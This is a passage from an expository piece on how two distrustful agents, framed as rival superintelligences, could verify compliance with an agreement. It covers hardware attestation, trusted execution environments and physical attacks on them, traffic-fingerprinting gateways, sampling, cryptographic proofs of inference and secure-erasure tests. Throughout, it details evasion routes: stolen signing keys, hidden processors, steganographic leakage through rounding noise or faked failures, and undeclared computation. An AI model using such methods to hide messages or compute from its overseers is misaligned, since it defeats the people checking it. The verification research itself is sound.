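The final value, *r*4, depends on all four pieces of software and on their order. Fund 2 has copies of all four, so it can calculate *r*4 for itself.

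Suppose Fund 1 installs an altered operating system that records the agreed payment program and then runs a different one. The loader measures the altered system before starting it, so its fingerprint is already in the register. The altered system can send the chip more measurements, but it would have to find one that turns the current value into *r*4, which is infeasible with a good hash function. Restarting the machine would clear the register, but the boot process would then record the altered system again.

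Nothing measures the boot code itself, so Fund 2 has to trust it. A TPM can't check it because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements. Malicious boot code could send the chip four correct measurements and then start any program. The boot code, the security chip and the processor all belong to the *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

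### One exchange, step by step

The chip signs its reports with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

A signature on the register value alone wouldn't be enough. Fund 1 could run the agreed program on Monday, save the signed report, load a different program on Tuesday, and send Monday's report. To prevent this, Fund 2 sends a new random number, called a challenge, with each request:

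1. Fund 2 calculates *r*4 from the agreed software. It then picks a random number, *N*, from about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities and sends it to Fund 1's machine.
2. The machine passes *N* to its security chip, which signs a report containing *N* and the current value of the register.
3. The machine returns the report with a chain of certificates. For example, the manufacturer's main key might sign a certificate for a factory's key, which signs the certificate for the chip's key.
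4. Fund 2 already has the manufacturer's main public key. It uses this key to check the chain, and confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
5. Fund 2 uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the report contains *N* and *r*4.

Monday's report would fail at the last step because it contains a different random number.

Fund 1 could still use an attested machine to answer challenges and conduct its business on another. To prevent this, the attested machine can create a new key pair, keep the private key, and send Fund 2 the public key, signed by the chip. Fund 2 then encrypts its messages with it, so only the attested machine can read them.

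In practice, it is hard to tie a machine's report about the program it runs to the connection that carries the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of doing so. None prevented a user from checking a genuine machine and then sending data to a malicious one. The flaw affected real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

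### From laptops to AI chips

With a TPM, Fund 2 has to trust Fund 1's whole operating system, which may contain millions of lines of code. It has to trust less if the program runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that isolates the program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the program's memory, measures the program as it loads, and signs the report. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that one party then runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data.

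Intel's SGX protects individual programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Cloud companies sell these features as *confidential computing*, meant to let customers rent machines without exposing their data to the cloud company.

Nvidia's H100 brought confidential computing to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large neural networks. Nvidia fuses a key into each H100 during manufacture. The accelerator works with a protected virtual machine on an ordinary Intel or AMD processor, and the customer checks reports from both. A developer can then run a model in someone else's data centre with evidence that the chips are genuine and that the data centre's owner can't copy the weights.

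Some researchers want to build on this to check how companies and countries use AI. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining reports from individual chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls, so that outsiders could check a whole data centre. The operator might then prove that a model has certain safeguards, or a certain general design, without revealing its weights.

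*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and putting both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor could report on the chip's work, such as how much computing went into training a model. It could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or a group of states.

These plans are far from ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most useful for checking compliance with treaties were also the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters that count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

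### What a valid report establishes

If a report passes every check, Fund 2 knows that someone with a certain private key signed a certain measurement after Fund 2 sent its challenge. Fund 2 can conclude that Fund 1's machine is running the agreed program only if several other things are also true.

| What must also be true | How Fund 1 could make it false |
|---|---|
| The private key never left the chip | Extract the key and use it to sign false reports |
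| The manufacturer is honest | Get the manufacturer to hand over a key or certify a fake chip |
| The boot code and firmware measure correctly | Exploit a flaw in them |
| The software can't change after the machine measures it | Take control of the program once it is running |
| The measured program decides what the agent does | Run the program and ignore its output |

The manufacturer's honesty matters because the manufacturer could keep copies of the keys it puts in its chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who works with these systems, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the basic key material for their processors, and that a government could then secretly order them to hand it over. The post describes this as speculative.

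Flaws in firmware are common, but manufacturers can usually fix them. In August 2026, Intel released updates for flaws it rated high severity in the module that manages TDX's protected virtual machines (Intel, 2026). Intel's reports also show how up to date the machine is, so a verifier can refuse one that lacks the latest fixes. This protects Fund 2 from flaws that Intel knows about, but not from a flaw that only Fund 1 has found.

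### TEE.fail

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attack they called TEE.fail could let a person with physical access to a server extract the keys used to sign its reports. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack worked on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on those systems, so an attacker could run AI software unprotected while reports showed it as protected.

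The forged reports passed as valid. *Physical integrity* describes one that received Intel's highest trust rating even though its measurements were nonsense. The researchers also built a bot that produced false reports signed with a genuine Intel key. In November Intel updated its list of revoked certificates, so verifiers with the new list should reject the bot's reports.

Intel could do this because the researchers had published their work. Fund 1 would keep a stolen key secret, so Intel would have no reason to revoke the certificate. Fredrikson warns that even one leaked key can undermine the whole system, because anyone who holds it can sign any measurement, and a verifier that accepts every genuine chip will accept the result. Fund 2 could reduce the risk by accepting reports from only one particular chip, but that chip would be in Fund 1's building.

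Intel's response to *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products do not guarantee protection against physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position and planned no fix. Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many cloud customers, who mostly worry about hackers and curious employees. Large data centres have guards and cameras, and a cloud company that attacked its own customers could lose its business. These protections don't help Fund 2, because the party it doesn't trust is Fund 1, which owns the machine and can work on it for as long as it likes without having to break in.

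The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another physical attack, which uses equipment costing less than $200 and could make an attacker's software pass as trusted on an up-to-date Intel system.

Intel is also working on a way to show who owns a machine, which an ordinary report doesn't reveal. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a format for signed statements that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A customer could use such a statement to insist on a machine owned by a large cloud company, which presumably keeps it under guard. For Fund 2, the statement would only confirm that the machine belongs to Fund 1.

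### Change after inspection

Even a genuine report describes the machine only as it was when it loaded the software. Fredrikson points out that an attacker might later take over the program through a flaw such as a buffer overflow, in which too much input overwrites other data in memory. The register would still hold the value for the original program.

Fund 1 could do this to its own machine. It could publish a program with a subtle flaw, load it, pass Fund 2's check, and then send the program a message that exploits the flaw. Fund 2 should therefore also ask for a proof that no input can make the program run other code. Fund 2 needs both the report, which identifies the program, and the proof, which covers what that program can do later.

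The measurement also has to include any data that affect the program's decisions. If the payment program reads the charity's account number from a separate file, Fund 1 can change the file without changing the program's hash. For a neural network, the measurement has to include the weights as well as the code that runs them. If the network keeps learning, its hash will keep changing, so Fund 2 would have to approve each update or rely on a fixed program that limits what the network can do.

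More simply, Fund 1 could pass a check at noon, restart the machine with different software, and switch back before the next check. Newer TPMs include a count of restarts in their signed reports. If the count is the same in two reports, Fund 2 knows that the machine didn't restart in between. But no report can show what software Fund 1 will load later.

Fund 2 doesn't have to watch the machine constantly if the payment depends on the agreed program. A TPM can *seal* a secret, meaning it releases the secret only when the register has a specified value. Suppose the chip creates a new signing key and seals it to *r*4, and Fund 1's bank agrees to accept only payment orders signed with that key. Fund 1 can load other software, but the register will then have a different value, so that software won't be able to sign a payment. Fund 1 can still turn the machine off and leave the charity with nothing,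 but it can't send that money to the street cleaners.

Sealing also makes it harder for Fund 1 to run the agreed program and ignore its output, because no other program can spend the money. The arrangement still depends on the bank and the security of the chip, and it covers only the money in that account, not other machines and resources Fund 1 may have. Two superintelligences without a bank would need something else controlled by the sealed key that both could trust, such as a lock on a store of fuel or materials.

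### Attestation by stopwatch

Another kind of attestation needs no secret keys, so an attacker has none to steal and no manufacturer has to certify anything. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and colleagues described a version called SWATT for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sets a task that the machine can finish in time only if its memory holds the agreed software.

Suppose Fund 1's machine has a million memory locations. Random data fill any that the agreed software doesn't use, and Fund 2 knows what every location should contain. Fund 2 sends a random starting number. The machine uses it to choose a location, reads what is there, mixes the result into a running total, and goes on to the next location. It repeats this 14 million times and returns the total. Fund 2 does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the answers.

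After 14 million random reads, the chance that the machine has never read a particular location is about *e*<sup>−14</sup>, which is less than one in a million. If Fund 1 has changed even one location, the machine will almost certainly read it and get the wrong total. Fund 1 can't calculate the correct total in advance because it doesn't know the starting number.

To cheat, Fund 1 could keep the original contents of the changed locations somewhere else. Before each read, its program would check whether it had changed that location and, if so, use the original contents. The total would then be right, but the extra checks would take time.

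Suppose an honest machine needs 20 processor steps per read, and the extra check adds 2. If the processor runs a billion steps per second, the honest machine takes 0.28 seconds and the cheating one takes 0.308 seconds. Fund 2 could reject any answer that takes longer than 0.29 seconds. Internet delays can vary by more than the 0.028-second difference, so Fund 2 would have to be close to the machine or set a longer task.

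This works only if Fund 2 knows how fast Fund 1's hardware can be. If Fund 1 has secretly installed a processor that is 10 per cent faster, the cheating program also finishes in 0.28 seconds, and Fund 2 can't tell the difference. Fund 1 could also cheat without faster hardware if it found a way to do each read in 18 steps instead of 20, which would leave time for the extra check. Fund 2 therefore also needs to know the fastest possible program for the task, and it is usually very hard to prove that no faster program exists.

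The machine could also pass the calculation to a faster computer. One four times as fast could finish in 0.07 seconds, so it could be thousands of kilometres away and still return the answer in time. Fund 2 would have to cut off all the machine's other communications during the test and make sure that it had no hidden memory where Fund 1 could keep the original data.

Even small sensors have proved difficult to test this way. In 2009 Claude Castelluccia and colleagues described ways for altered sensors to pass, although some of SWATT's designers disputed that the attacks worked against a correct version of their method. Sensors are a relatively easy case because the tester knows which processor they contain and how fast it runs, whereas a superintelligence might build processors much faster than its rival believes possible.

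A timing test would be more useful on the crude hardware that two cautious agents might choose for an agreement. If both had examined the processor and knew that the machine contained nothing else, the test could show which software was in its memory. The agents would then not need a signed report, though they would still need to inspect the machine physically.

### A manufacturer both sides trust

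Attestation with keys works today largely because both sides trust the same few companies. A hospital and a cloud company may distrust each other, but both can buy Intel processors and accept Intel's certificates. Two rival superintelligences might each design and make their own chips, which could leave them without a manufacturer they both trust.

If Fund 1 makes the chip, Fund 2 has no more reason to trust its certificate than Fund 1's promise, because Fund 1 could keep a copy of the private key and sign any measurement it wanted. If Fund 2 makes the chip, Fund 1 has reason to fear that it will leak secrets or contain a hidden off switch. Fund 2 couldn't be sure of the chip either, because it would sit in Fund 1's building, where Fund 1 could try to extract the key. Even if the key stayed secret, a security chip that relied on Fund 1's processor for its measurements could sign false ones.

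A neutral manufacturer would need to be honest and able to keep both rivals out of its factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the threat from states willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat checks. Two superintelligences could be more dangerous, and any third party might be much weaker than either. The agents could instead use chips made before either of them existed, since neither could have interfered with the design. But they would still have to know where the chips had been since then, and old chips have flaws that a superintelligence could probably find.

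Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rival groups of countries might manage without a neutral manufacturer. The rivals could examine an existing design together, or create a new one together and require every designer to justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Joint design seems the better choice, because a subtle flaw in a finished design can be very hard to recognize.

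The countries would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing representatives of each group there and testing a random sample of the finished devices. If the inspectors test one device in a thousand and can recognize an altered one, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a cheat who alters a thousand devices, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if the cheat alters a single device. Sampling would therefore work much better for a treaty that covers huge numbers of AI chips than for an agreement that depends on one machine.

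Aarne and Petrie also suggest pairing two chips, one from each side, and locking the device whenever the chips' outputs differ. Both sides have to trust whatever compares the outputs, so they suggest protecting it with several enclosures, one inside another, each made by a different side. Either side could still block the device, so this arrangement suits promises not to do something better than promises to act.

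Such schemes may be more practical for superintelligences than for governments, because superintelligences could examine designs faster and more thoroughly. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) finds that no single technique yet gives enough protection against tampering during a chip's design and manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites this finding as a reason to look for ways of checking a data centre that don't rely on a processor both sides trust.

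## Checking a machine's work without trusting its chips

Fund 2 may be able to check the work of Fund 1's machine without solving the hard problem of showing that its processor has no hidden circuits. If Fund 2 knows the machine's input and output, it can run the agreed program on the same input and compare the outputs. If they match, any hidden circuit in Fund 1's processor did not change the output on that run.

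But Fund 1 won't want to show Fund 2 all its messages or hand over the weights that Fund 2 would need to repeat the calculation. The methods below are meant to let Fund 2 check the work while Fund 1 keeps its secrets.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would sit on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes the larger system around it, including what happens when the verifier wants to check something. Suppose Fund 1's AI system runs in a data centre with a single optical fibre to the outside. The scheme would work roughly like this:

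1. The gateway removes places where Fund 1 could hide a message. Packets of network data contain fields that can hold almost any number, and the gaps between packets can carry a code. The gateway overwrites those fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. A computer that Fund 2 relies on hashes each batch of traffic and sends Fund 2 only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives Fund 1 a copy of everything that this computer sends. Fund 1 hashes the same traffic on its own hardware and compares the results, so it would notice if the computer sent anything else.
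4. Fund 1 stores the original traffic.
5. Later, Fund 2 picks some of the hashes at random. Fund 1 has to bring the matching originals into a sealed room in its own building, along with the weights and anything else needed to repeat the calculation.
6. Computers from both sides check that the originals match the hashes, rerun the agreed program on the recorded input, and compare the result with the recorded output. Only the verdict leaves the room, on a fibre that both sides can watch.

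Fund 1 can't replace an embarrassing message after Fund 2 asks for it, because it can't feasibly find a different message with the same hash. It also doesn't know, when it sends the message, whether Fund 2 will ask for it.

Some of the fields in step 1 have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections. If either fund chose the random numbers for these fields alone, it could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore have the two sides generate the numbers together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. If Fund 1 picked 0110 and Fund 2 picked 1010, the result is 1100. Neither can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. In practice, the numbers would have to be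 much longer, or each side could guess the other's from its hash.

### Parts that both sides inspect

In this design, the two funds never have to trust the same processor. Each relies on its own computers and watches what the other's computers send. But both have to inspect the equipment that controls who sees what, mainly the splitters, the isolators that let light travel only one way along a fibre, and the enclosures around them.

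A beam splitter divides a beam of light in two. It has no memory, clock or instructions, so it can't work correctly during an inspection and then differently on a preset date. An inspector can measure the light that comes out of each side, or remove the splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory. A processor, by contrast, may contain billions of transistors, and what it does can depend on any data it has ever received.

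A splitter also copies any signal hidden in the light itself, such as a change in its polarization. Each side therefore passes the other's transmissions through a device that converts the light to an electrical signal and back, removing such changes. A second splitter lets the sender check that the device didn't alter the message.

Rerunning an AI model in the sealed room takes powerful chips, and Fund 2 may not fully trust even the ones it bought itself. Cankaya's overview suggests pairing a fast, untrusted computer with a small, simple one that Fund 2 trusts. The small computer gives the fast one the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so a corrupted fast computer can't copy that output to make Fund 1 look honest.

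### How many items to check

If Fund 2 reran everything, it would need about as much computing power as Fund 1. It can learn a lot from a random sample instead. Suppose a share *p* of all the items break the agreement. One random check misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Fund 2 can work out how large *p* would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5 per cent chance:

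(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean checks, Fund 2 can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the outputs are bad. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent. The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit after 300 checks is the same for ten billion outputs as for a hundred thousand.

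Here, "95 per cent confident" means only that if 1 per cent or more of the items were bad, a set of 300 checks would come out clean no more than about one time in 20. The probability that Fund 1 stayed below 1 per cent also depends on how likely it was to cheat in the first place.

The rule depends on Fund 2 sampling from a complete list. The list omits any calculation whose results never crossed the gateway and anything from a building that Fund 2 doesn't know about. Fund 2 also has to count missing originals as violations, or Fund 1 could discard the ones that would incriminate it.

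It also assumes that Fund 2 recognizes a violation when it sees one. Rerunning the program can show that Fund 1 used a different model, but not that the agreed model's harmless-looking answer was a coded instruction. If Fund 2 recognizes only a fraction *d* of the bad items it examines, each check finds a violation with probability *pd*, and the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). If it recognizes one in ten, 300 clean checks rule out only a bad share above about 10 per cent, and if it recognizes none, no number of clean checks can rule out any bad share.

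Even a tiny share of bad answers can be too much. Cankaya's overview gives the example of 200,000 AI chips answering about 17 billion requests a day. A limit of 0.03 per cent would still allow about 5 million bad answers a day. If only one answer were bad, 10,000 random checks would have about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of finding it. Fund 2 would need to check 95 per cent of all the answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

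Sampling therefore suits agreements in which the harm grows with the amount of cheating, such as a limit on how much work an AI system may do for an army. It doesn't suit agreements that can be ruined by a single output, such as the design of a new weapon or an order that empties Fund 1's account. Fund 2 would have to check every such output before it took effect. This is practical for payment orders, which are few and easy to recognize, but much less so for ideas.

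### Cost, rounding and training

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. This estimate leaves out the sealed room and the people and sensors needed to ensure the building has no hidden radio. Nobody has tested the full design. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built similar traffic-scrubbing devices that run at that speed. In a working draft of an overview, Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes and sets a target cost of under 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, but gives no evidence yet that the whole system can meet this target.

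Repeating a calculation exactly is also hard. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question even when it is set to always choose the most likely next token. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and the second 0.4 is lost the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model chooses and then every token after it.

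If Fund 2 tolerates such differences, Fund 1 can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain available even with careful checking. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a trillion-byte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and Fund 1 controls every answer. Fund 1 could remove most of this capacity by recording the details that affect rounding, such as how many requests each chip handled at once, so that the sealed room could reproduce them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has also released software that always adds numbers in the same order, reportedly with little loss of speed.

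Where exact repetition isn't possible, a statistical comparison can still catch large substitutions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly used a cheaper version of a model with its numbers stored in only 4 bits. With compressed records of the model's internal activity, the test needed only two tokens. This would be very useful to a customer, but probably less useful to Fund 2, whose rival might follow the agreement almost all the time and change one important answer.

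Training is the hardest case. The gateway monitors traffic that enters and leaves the building, but during training thousands of chips exchange results inside it. The auditor might have to take over the whole data centre to repeat even part of a run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the run into blocks and recording the state at the start and end of each, so that an auditor can recompute any block without repeating the others. However, the auditor has to accept small numerical differences, and the method runs its checks in trusted execution environments, so it again relies on the manufacturer.

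Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into verifying inference, the use of trained models. Checks on inference could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allows some training needs a way to check that training. Similarly, two AI systems that keep learning would have to stop for as long as their agreement lasted if they could verify only inference.

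### Proving that a program gave an output

The sealed room is necessary because someone has to rerun the program with Fund 1's secret weights. A cryptographic proof could replace the room. Fund 1 publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them as a hash would, and attaches to each output a proof that those weights produced it from the stated input. Fund 2 can check the proof on its own computer without the weights. It doesn't have to trust Fund 1's chips, because even a corrupt chip can't feasibly produce a valid proof for a wrong output.

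Such proofs are possible because one random test can reveal an error anywhere in a long calculation. Roughly, they work like this:

1. Fund 1 writes every intermediate result of the calculation into a huge table and commits to it. The program's rules become equations between the entries, such as "the third entry is the product of the first two".
2. Fund 1 combines the equations into one polynomial, built so that it is zero everywhere if every equation is true. If even one equation is false, the polynomial is almost certainly not zero everywhere.
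3. A polynomial of degree *d* that isn't zero everywhere can be zero at no more than *d* points. Fund 2 therefore checks its value at one random point.

If the degree is a million and Fund 2 picks from 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> points, a false polynomial passes with probability about 5 × 10<sup>−32</sup>. Fund 1 has to commit to the table before it knows the point. In practice, Fund 1 derives the point from a hash of the commitment, so it can produce the proof without waiting for Fund 2.

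The main drawback has been the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) put the usual overhead at no less than a thousand times the original calculation, and cited a system that took about 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. By November 2026 the overhead was far smaller. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does the same for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

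| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| What a proof normally covers | Every token of a reply, including random choices and where the reply stops | The one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens a second |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 141 MB | 19 MB |
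| Time to check a proof | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

The two overheads aren't strictly comparable, because each team measured against a different way of running its model, but both are low enough for occasional use. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of FlashProve's test model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number.

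Fund 1 could commit to all its outputs and prove only those that Fund 2 picks at random. Cankaya's overview gives figures for an older system that needed 803 seconds of chip time per proof. A hundred chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out more than 0.028 per cent of the outputs being bad. Those chips would be 0.05 per cent of the total in a data centre with 200,000.

These systems have other limitations. Sable avoids rounding problems by proving the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3 per cent of the time, so the two funds would have to agree on the whole-number version and actually run it. Sable's proofs also leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve's proofs are *zero-knowledge*, which means they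 reveal only that the claim is true, but one commitment to the weights covers only about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial AI services in which secrecy doesn't limit the number of proofs.

FlashProve's team proved in Lean that the method is secure. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three forms, a paper, a Lean version and the code that runs, and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. The translation claim therefore also applies to the software that makes and checks the proofs.

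Anchuri and colleagues offer a check that takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The prover commits to the activity of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer and checks that its value follows from the neurons that feed into it. It then moves to one of those at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. The prover needs only milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the check caught substituted models and several attempts to forge the values. The tests covered only attacks the researchers thought of, and a superintelligence might think of better ones.

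They also describe a way to settle a dispute between two computers, which would suit the sealed room. Suppose Fund 1's and Fund 2's computers rerun the same calculation and disagree. The computers compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the section that contains the first disagreement, and after about 30 rounds they have narrowed a billion steps to one, which a very simple computer can check. This works if at least one of the two computers is honest and the calculation is exactly repeatable.

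Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof about a 512-token sample took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so for now these proofs can cover only a tiny part of a run.

For the original deal, proofs of inference may already be enough. Fund 1's bank could refuse any payment order that doesn't come with a proof that the agreed program produced it from a message signed by Fund 2. Fund 2 would then not have to trust Fund 1's processor or rely on a security chip in Fund 1's building. It would still need to know that the agreed program was good, since a proof of inference works just as well for a network with a backdoor.

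### Comparing warheads without seeing inside

Nuclear inspectors trying to confirm that a warhead is real face the same conflict between proof and secrecy, and there is still no electronic instrument that both they and the host country trust. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, describes a zero-knowledge proof made with radiographic film, which never records the warhead's design.

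Suppose the inspector accepts that object A is a real warhead, and the host claims that object B is identical to it.

1. The host secretly prepares two films, each already exposed with the negative of A's radiograph (the image that X-rays or neutrons make after passing through it). It seals them in envelopes.
2. The inspector decides at random which envelope goes behind A and which goes behind B.
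3. The two sides expose both objects to the radiation, which adds a positive image to each negative.
4. They open the envelopes. If each object matches its negative, both films are a flat, even grey.

At one spot, for example, A might let through 30 units of radiation, so the host has already exposed the film there to 70. At another spot, A lets through 80 and the earlier exposure was 20, so both spots total 100. If B is a fake that lets through 50 units at the first spot, the total there is 120, and part of an image appears.

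The host could try to cheat by preparing one of the negatives from the fake. This works only if the inspector puts that negative behind the fake, which has a probability of one half. After ten rounds, the host's chance of never being caught is one in 1,024. With many objects, a single round is enough. To show that 25 objects match A, the host prepares 26 negatives, and the inspector matches them to the objects at random. If one object is a fake, the negative made from it has a 1 in 26 chance of ending up behind it, so the inspector catches the host about 96 per cent of the time.

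An honest host's films reveal nothing, because the inspector already knew they would come out grey, but a cheating host risks revealing part of a design in the leftover image. The method uses film instead of electronics because film has no hidden switches. Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with a grid of non-electronic neutron detectors in place of film. The method assumes that no two significantly different objects have the same radiograph, and the inspector still needs another reason to believe that A is real.

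Philippe and colleagues also describe a way to use electronics that only one side trusts. The inspector brings an instrument that can show only "pass" or "fail". The host uses it inside a box that blocks radio signals, commits to the results without revealing them, and keeps the instrument. The host can then take it apart and test it for as long as needed, and reveals the results only once satisfied that it worked as the inspector claimed. Fund 2 could supply chips for the sealed room on the same terms, without taking them back.

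### What else the machine did

The check verifies only the outputs or objects that the prover presents, whether it uses hashes, polynomials or film. An inspector who confirms that twenty-five warheads match learns nothing about a twenty-sixth in another bunker. Similarly, a valid proof shows that the agreed program turns a given input into a given output, but it doesn't rule out that the same chips ran a different program an hour earlier.

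The gateway goes further, because it covers everything that leaves through the cables. But Cankaya and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every bit. Fund 1 could fake a hardware failure and encode information in the choice of token at which an answer breaks off. The researchers estimate that in a data centre with 200,000 chips, this method could leak about 1,000 bits a day without raising the failure rate above normal. That is far too little to smuggle out a model, but a hidden program could spend a month working out the best moment to attack Fund 2 and then send out that date and time in a few dozen bits.

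## Computation the inspector is never shown

Even if Fund 2 has settled the other three claims, it still doesn't know whether the completeness claim is true, which says that no other program or machine acts for Fund 1. Fund 1 can show that a program runs somewhere with one convincing demonstration, but to show that no other program runs anywhere, it has to account for everything it owns, and Fund 2 has to know that nothing is missing from the account.

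A search that finds nothing makes a hidden machine less likely but doesn't rule it out. Say Fund 2 thinks there is an even chance that Fund 1 keeps a second computer in one of 100 buildings, each equally likely. If it searches 90 of them and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. But Fund 1 would put the computer in a building that inspectors can't enter, so Fund 2 learns almost nothing from finding the other 90 empty. Fund 2 may also be wrong that there are only 100 buildings. The 3/*n* rule for random checks has the same limitation, because it covers only activity that Fund 1 has declared.

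The missing computation could be in the spare capacity of a machine that Fund 2 has already inspected, or on a machine that Fund 1 never declared. Or Fund 2 may have inspected the whole of an honest agent that is only a delegate of something larger.

### Filling the memory

A hidden program has to be stored somewhere. If Fund 2 could fill all the storage on Fund 1's machine with data it chose, no hidden program could remain, and Fund 1 could then load the agreed software. Engineers call this a *proof of secure erasure*. In the simplest version, Fund 2 sends random numbers, Fund 1 stores them, and Fund 2 asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random numbers don't compress, so a machine that can return all of them has no room for anything else.

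In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes its attempt to do this for AI hardware. A full rack can hold about 500 terabytes, and sending enough numbers to fill it would take two to three hours over a typical data-centre link, so Amodo had the machine generate them from a short seed. Fund 1 could then cheat by deleting the numbers and regenerating whichever ones Fund 2 asked for. To prevent that, Amodo made each number a hash of earlier ones, so that replacing a missing number requires repeating a long series of steps, and set a deadline for every answer.

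The deadline was one millisecond. Amodo's processor could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or about 40,900 before the deadline, and replacing any number that the verifier might request took at least 65,536 hashes. A cheat with that processor would answer too late, but one whose processor was secretly 1.6 times as fast would answer in time. The stopwatch test had the same weakness. Here, though, the margin seems easy to widen. If each replacement took about a million hashes, the secret processor would have to be 25 times as fast as expected. By Amodo's rule for how the work grows, the wipe would take only about 1.6 times as long, though nobody has tested that extrapolation.

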